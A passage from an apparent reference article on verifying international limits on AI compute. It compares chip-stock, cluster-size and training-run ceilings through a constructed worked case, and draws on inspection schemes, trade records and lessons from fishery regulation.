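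Trade records can still expose large gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per H100, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. Customs records cannot show where those chips are now, or whether one buyer has enough of them for a large training run.

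### Tracking chips from the factory

Registering chips from the factory onward would avoid much of this detective work. Inspectors could check the records of TSMC and Nvidia, and also those of the only three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips.

Such a registry would not cover older chips, but their share of the world's computing power shrinks quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips sold in the previous year would make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, and those sold in the previous two years about 84 per cent. A registry started two years before a treaty took effect would therefore contain factory records for most of the world's computing power. Governments would have to account for the older chips in other ways, because the remaining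 16 per cent would still be far more than enough to exceed a low ceiling on training runs.

### Declarations, inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors can compare declarations with sales records. In a case that Epoch AI cites, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at the company's sites. An inspector could not tell from the difference of 50,000 where the chips went, but would know which company to question. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. A government determined to cheat would leave its secret chips off the declaration.

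*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised equipment for data centres. It also proposes that inspectors compare each building with its declared design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. These work best when other evidence has already narrowed the search. Suppose a treaty allows 50 visits a year and one data centre above 10 megawatts is breaking the rules. If there are 1,325 data centres of that size, the upper end of the estimate, inspectors who chose at random would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting the right one. If records reduced the list to 100, the chance would be 50 per cent.

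Governments may also disagree about how many visits to allow. During talks on the 1963 nuclear test ban, instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections would have created opportunities for spying. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each side's preferred number of inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty left out underground tests. An AI treaty that left out everything satellites might miss would exempt sites of up to about 10,000 H100s, and a site of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in under ten months.

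Whistleblowers could reveal a site that satellites and records had missed. Nobody knows how likely they are to come forward, but exposure becomes more likely as more people know the secret. If each person had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 64 per cent for a project known to 50 people and 18 per cent for one known to ten. Real decisions are not independent, because one arrest could frighten everyone else into silence. Protection and rewards might make each person more likely to report, but smaller sites employ fewer people, so whistleblowers too would help least with the holdings that are hardest to find.

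## The combinations compared on one worked case

Suppose each party to a treaty holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents. Negotiators can freeze that stock, forbid clusters above 50,000 H100-equivalents, forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or combine these limits. Inspectors will miss some chips under any treaty, so the limits here are for the chips they can count. No published proposal uses this set of numbers. We constructed the case for this reference and calculated the results at the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip.

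The whole stock performs 4 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10^28 a year. It would fill 20 clusters of the largest permitted size, each able to perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year.

### What each combination allows

In the table, "no limit" means that a party could always do more by buying chips, and "no minimum" means that it could always finish sooner. The last column assumes that clusters working together on one model are 70 per cent as efficient as a single large cluster.

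| Limits in force | Largest run in a year (FLOP) | Runs of 10^26 FLOP a year | Shortest time to 10^26 FLOP | Shortest time if clusters work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 1.26 × 10^28 | 126 | 2.9 days | 2.9 days |
| Run | 10^26 | No limit | No minimum | No minimum |
| Cluster | 6.3 × 10^26 | No limit | 58 days | No minimum |
| Stock and run | 10^26 | 126 | 2.9 days | 2.9 days |
| Stock and cluster | 6.3 × 10^26 | 126 | 58 days | 4.1 days |
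| Run and cluster | 10^26 | No limit | 58 days | No minimum |
| All three | 10^26 | 126 | 58 days | 4.1 days |

If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, a party that doubled its chips could complete 252 runs a year instead of 126. If it limited only the size of clusters, a developer willing to wait two years could reach 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in one cluster.

Adding a cluster ceiling to the stock and run ceilings lengthens each run from 2.9 days to 58, without changing the size or number of runs. This gives inspectors more time to act. If developers had to report runs at 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have 52 days before a run in one cluster reached the run ceiling, compared with 2.6 days for a run on the whole stock. If a party openly set out to break the run ceiling, a run in one cluster would have reached only 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP after a month, while a run on the whole stock would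 have passed 10^27.

The delay also limits how many models can build on one another, because a developer that trains each model on the previous one's outputs has to finish one before starting the next. It could in principle complete 126 such models in a year if each run used the whole stock, ignoring the time needed to generate the data, but only six if each run were confined to one cluster. The other 19 clusters could train more models in the meantime, but they couldn't speed up the sequence.

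### How much depends on keeping clusters apart

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption. Epoch AI's formula for training across many sites gives about 56 per cent for 20 clusters, and real losses could be higher or lower. The next table varies the figure for a party with stock and cluster ceilings but no run ceiling.

| Efficiency of 20 clusters working together | Time to match a 10^26 FLOP run | Equivalent of a one-year run (FLOP) |
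|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 days | 8.8 × 10^27 |
| 56% | 5.2 days | 7 × 10^27 |
| 30% | 9.6 days | 3.8 × 10^27 |
| 10% | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 5% | 58 days | 6.3 × 10^26 |

Using 20 clusters together is faster than using one as long as efficiency stays above 5 per cent, the cluster ceiling divided by the stock. At 10 per cent, the 20 clusters would finish in half the time.

If the run ceiling covered all the sites together, the developer could still finish in days but could not exceed 10^26 FLOP in total.

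Negotiators might respond by requiring smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have more places to inspect. With a ceiling of 1,000 chips, each party would have 1,000 clusters instead of 20. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would instead forbid parties from spreading chips over so many locations that monitoring became infeasible, and its technical agency could order a party to move chips into fewer facilities. Putting many small clusters in one building with slow links between them would keep both the clusters small and the locations few, but the owner could quickly reconnect them into a larger cluster.

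### Which substitutions remain

In the next table, a substitution is blocked if the rules forbid it, slowed if they limit how much of it a party can do in a year, and open if they don't limit it. The table assumes that inspectors add up a run's operations across all sites but leave out the computing used to generate training data. The cluster ceiling applies only to chips at one site, and each inference chip counts as a quarter of a chip.

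| Limits in force | More runs | Longer runs | Joined clusters | Inference | Synthetic data | Reclassified chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Open |
| Run | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Cluster | Open | Slowed | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Stock and run | Slowed | Blocked | Blocked | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Open |
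| Stock and cluster | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Open |
| Run and cluster | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| All three | Slowed | Blocked | Blocked | Slowed | Slowed | Slowed | Open |

The reasons are:

- More runs: only the stock ceiling limits how many runs a party can do.
- Longer runs: a run ceiling counts operations however long they take. The stock and cluster ceilings only limit how many operations fit into a year.
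- Joined clusters: a run ceiling blocks a larger model but not a faster finish. A cluster ceiling would block both if it treated all clusters working on one model as a single cluster.
- Inference: only the stock ceiling limits how many copies of a model can run, since copies can cooperate across clusters.
- Synthetic data: generating it uses chips, so the stock ceiling slows it. If data generation counted towards the run ceiling, that ceiling would slow it too.
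- Reclassified chips: with a quarter count, a party could hold up to 4 million inference chips. If they trained at 60 per cent of a normal chip's speed, it could complete 303 runs a year instead of 126.
- Hidden chips: inspectors can't apply a ceiling to chips they don't know about.

The discount for inference chips would do further damage if it also applied to clusters. A cluster that counted as 50,000 chips could then contain 200,000 inference chips and reach 10^26 FLOP in 24 days instead of 58. Negotiators who want a discount should apply it only to the stock ceiling and count every chip in a cluster at its full training speed.

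"Slowed" can also mean very little when the stock is this large. A run at the ceiling uses only 0.8 per cent of the year's computing, so a party could complete ten and still have 92 per cent left for inference and data. If it completed only one, and the model generating the data were the same size as the one trained on it, it could generate about 375 texts for every one it used in training. It could then discard almost everything and keep the best. A party with 50,000 chips would have to choose between more runs and more inference and data, because each run would use 16 per cent of its computing for the year.

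The same surplus makes it hard to monitor declared chips. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.2 per cent of the stock's working time before the unaccounted time was too short for one training run at the ceiling.

### Lessons from limits on fishing

Fisheries regulators have capped inputs for decades, and economists have studied how fleets respond. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* calculates fishing effort as engine power times days at sea times the share of vessels in use, much as a training run's compute is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run.

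The Canadian government limited the number of vessels in British Columbia's salmon fishery from the 1969 season, issuing about 5,800 licences. Owners then fished harder with each vessel, so in 1971 the government also limited tonnage. For the rest of the decade, the government added rules and owners found ways around them, while fish stocks continued to decline.

Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, used 1982 data to compare the cost of this substitution with the cost of having too many vessels or the wrong types. After paying for labour and capital, the fleet lost an estimated $39 million that year. Removing 1,004 surplus vessels, 22 per cent of the fleet, would have turned the loss into a gain of $14 million. Substitution cost less because owners had only limited ways to replace tonnage with other inputs. Dupont measured profits, not protection of fish, but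 treaty drafters can still learn from the result that setting the total too high can matter more than leaving a loophole. A stock ceiling of a million chips combined with a run ceiling of 10^26 FLOP sets the total too high.

Substitution also varies by industry. *Restricted capacity and rent dissipation in a regulated open access fishery* (Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart, 2011) simulated a cap on fishing capital with data from Alaska's pollock fishery. Firms' earnings depended on how easily they could use an unrestricted input to work the restricted one harder. *Firm behavior under quantity controls* (Squires, 2016) developed a general theory of firms that face several quantity limits at once and applied it to a Malaysian fishery. Boat owners there could not replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones. They used the inputs together, so a limit on one would also tend to reduce the others.

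Computing differs from the Malaysian fishery, where one well-chosen limit might be enough, because a developer can replace chips with time in exact proportion. Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations, so the only obstacle is how long the developer is willing to wait. A cluster ceiling therefore needs a run ceiling beside it unless the clusters are very small.

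### How to tell whether a limit is redundant

With separate clusters, three quantities determine the largest legal run:

**largest run = the smallest of (run ceiling), (cluster ceiling × speed per chip × time) and (stock ceiling × speed per chip × time)**

A limit restricts the size of runs only if it is the smallest of the three for some realistic training time. In the worked case, the run ceiling replaces the cluster ceiling as the smallest limit after 58 days, so it would be redundant if no developer trained for longer than that. Some developers might well train for longer, since even a year-long run would not be absurd.

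The table shows when changing a single number changes the answer, assuming that developers will train for up to a year.

| Change to the worked case | Runs at the ceiling per year | Time for one cluster to reach the run ceiling | Limit on the largest one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 58 days | Run ceiling |
| Speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip | 316 | 23 days | Run ceiling |
| Run ceiling of 10^25 FLOP | 1,260 | 5.8 days | Run ceiling |
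| Run ceiling of 10^27 FLOP | 12.6 | 1.6 years | Cluster ceiling |
| Cluster ceiling of 5,000 chips | 126 | 1.6 years | Cluster ceiling |
| Cluster ceiling of 500,000 chips | 126 | 5.8 days | Run ceiling |
| Stock ceiling of 50,000 chips | 6.3 | 58 days | Run ceiling |

Using the faster 8-bit rate makes every run shorter but doesn't change which limit is strictest. The strictest limit would change only if chips ran at less than about a sixth of the standard rate. The MIRI draft would allow something like this, because its technical agency could restrict how fast monitored chips run. Slowing 50,000 chips to a sixth of the standard rate would have the same effect on training as shrinking the cluster to about 8,000 chips.

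A run ceiling limits a one-year run more tightly than a cluster ceiling only if it is below 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, the most that one cluster can do in a year. If the run ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, a stock ceiling and a cluster ceiling would limit a one-year run more tightly than a stock ceiling and a run ceiling, as long as the clusters stayed separate. But 20 clusters working together at 70 per cent efficiency could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 41 days, so the run ceiling would still be needed.

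In the last row, the cluster ceiling is redundant because a party with only 50,000 chips could not build a larger cluster. No run or cluster ceiling can replace the stock ceiling, because neither limits how many runs or clusters a party may have. A limit of 20 clusters would come close to replacing the stock ceiling, but it would not count chips in warehouses.

Negotiators should repeat the test assuming that a party cheats. With a cluster ceiling of 5,000 chips, the run ceiling looks unnecessary for anyone who trains for less than 19 months. But if a party secretly connected its clusters, the run ceiling would be the only remaining limit on the size of the model. Negotiators could safely drop a limit only if another limit implied it and inspectors could reliably enforce that other limit.

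### Which limits to revise together

Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds within a year. Negotiators could keep the same protection by lowering the run ceiling to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But if they changed nothing else, a cluster would reach the new ceiling in 19 days instead of 58, and each party could complete 379 runs a year instead of 126. After three years at that pace, the ceiling would have fallen 27-fold, a cluster would reach it in about two days, and each party could complete about 3,400 runs a year.

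To preserve the 58 days, governments would have to lower the cluster ceiling in proportion to the run ceiling, to about 17,000 chips after the first year. To keep the number of runs at 126, they would also have to cut the stock to 333,000 chips. Lowering a run ceiling requires only a decision, but to cut the stock, each party would have to destroy or give up two-thirds of its chips. Governments would probably revise the run and cluster ceilings together and accept that the number of runs would grow. The MIRI draft's emergency procedure covers both ceilings but not chip production, so an emergency change would not reduce the number of chips.

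Fishing limits need revising much less often than AI limits. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* estimates that better methods raise catching power by an average of 3.5 per cent a year, so a fixed amount of nominal effort would take about 20 years to double in effect. At the threefold yearly rate that MIRI assumes for AI, the same doubling takes less than eight months.

Lower run ceilings also make hidden chips more dangerous. With 10,000 hidden H100s, passing a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP takes 289 days, but it would take 11 if the ceiling fell 27-fold. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling on paper after the search for hidden chips had passed what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point", where a measure stops working.

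### What these ceilings cannot block

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), any limit on training runs depends on two conditions. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models trained below the limit must not be dangerous. Distributed training threatens the first condition. Possible responses include limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making those clusters smaller and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though skilled developers might evade the providers, according to the paper. None of these measures would help if the second condition failed, because a developer could then train a dangerous model without exceeding any limit.

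The three ceilings also would not cover better algorithms or the use of far more inference on each of a few hundred answers. They would not cover training data bought from a company in a country outside the treaty either, unless the treaty specifically counted the computing used to produce it.

A broader definition of a run would help with one gap. The MIRI draft's definition includes large-scale searches in which a developer trains a model with many different settings to find the best ones. Inspectors could read this as treating the whole search as one run. In the worked case, a developer that used 10^26 FLOP on each of ten versions of a model would then have used 10^27 FLOP in one run and broken the ceiling. Ten unrelated projects of the same size would still be legal, and inspectors would need access to the developer's plans and results to distinguish them from a search.
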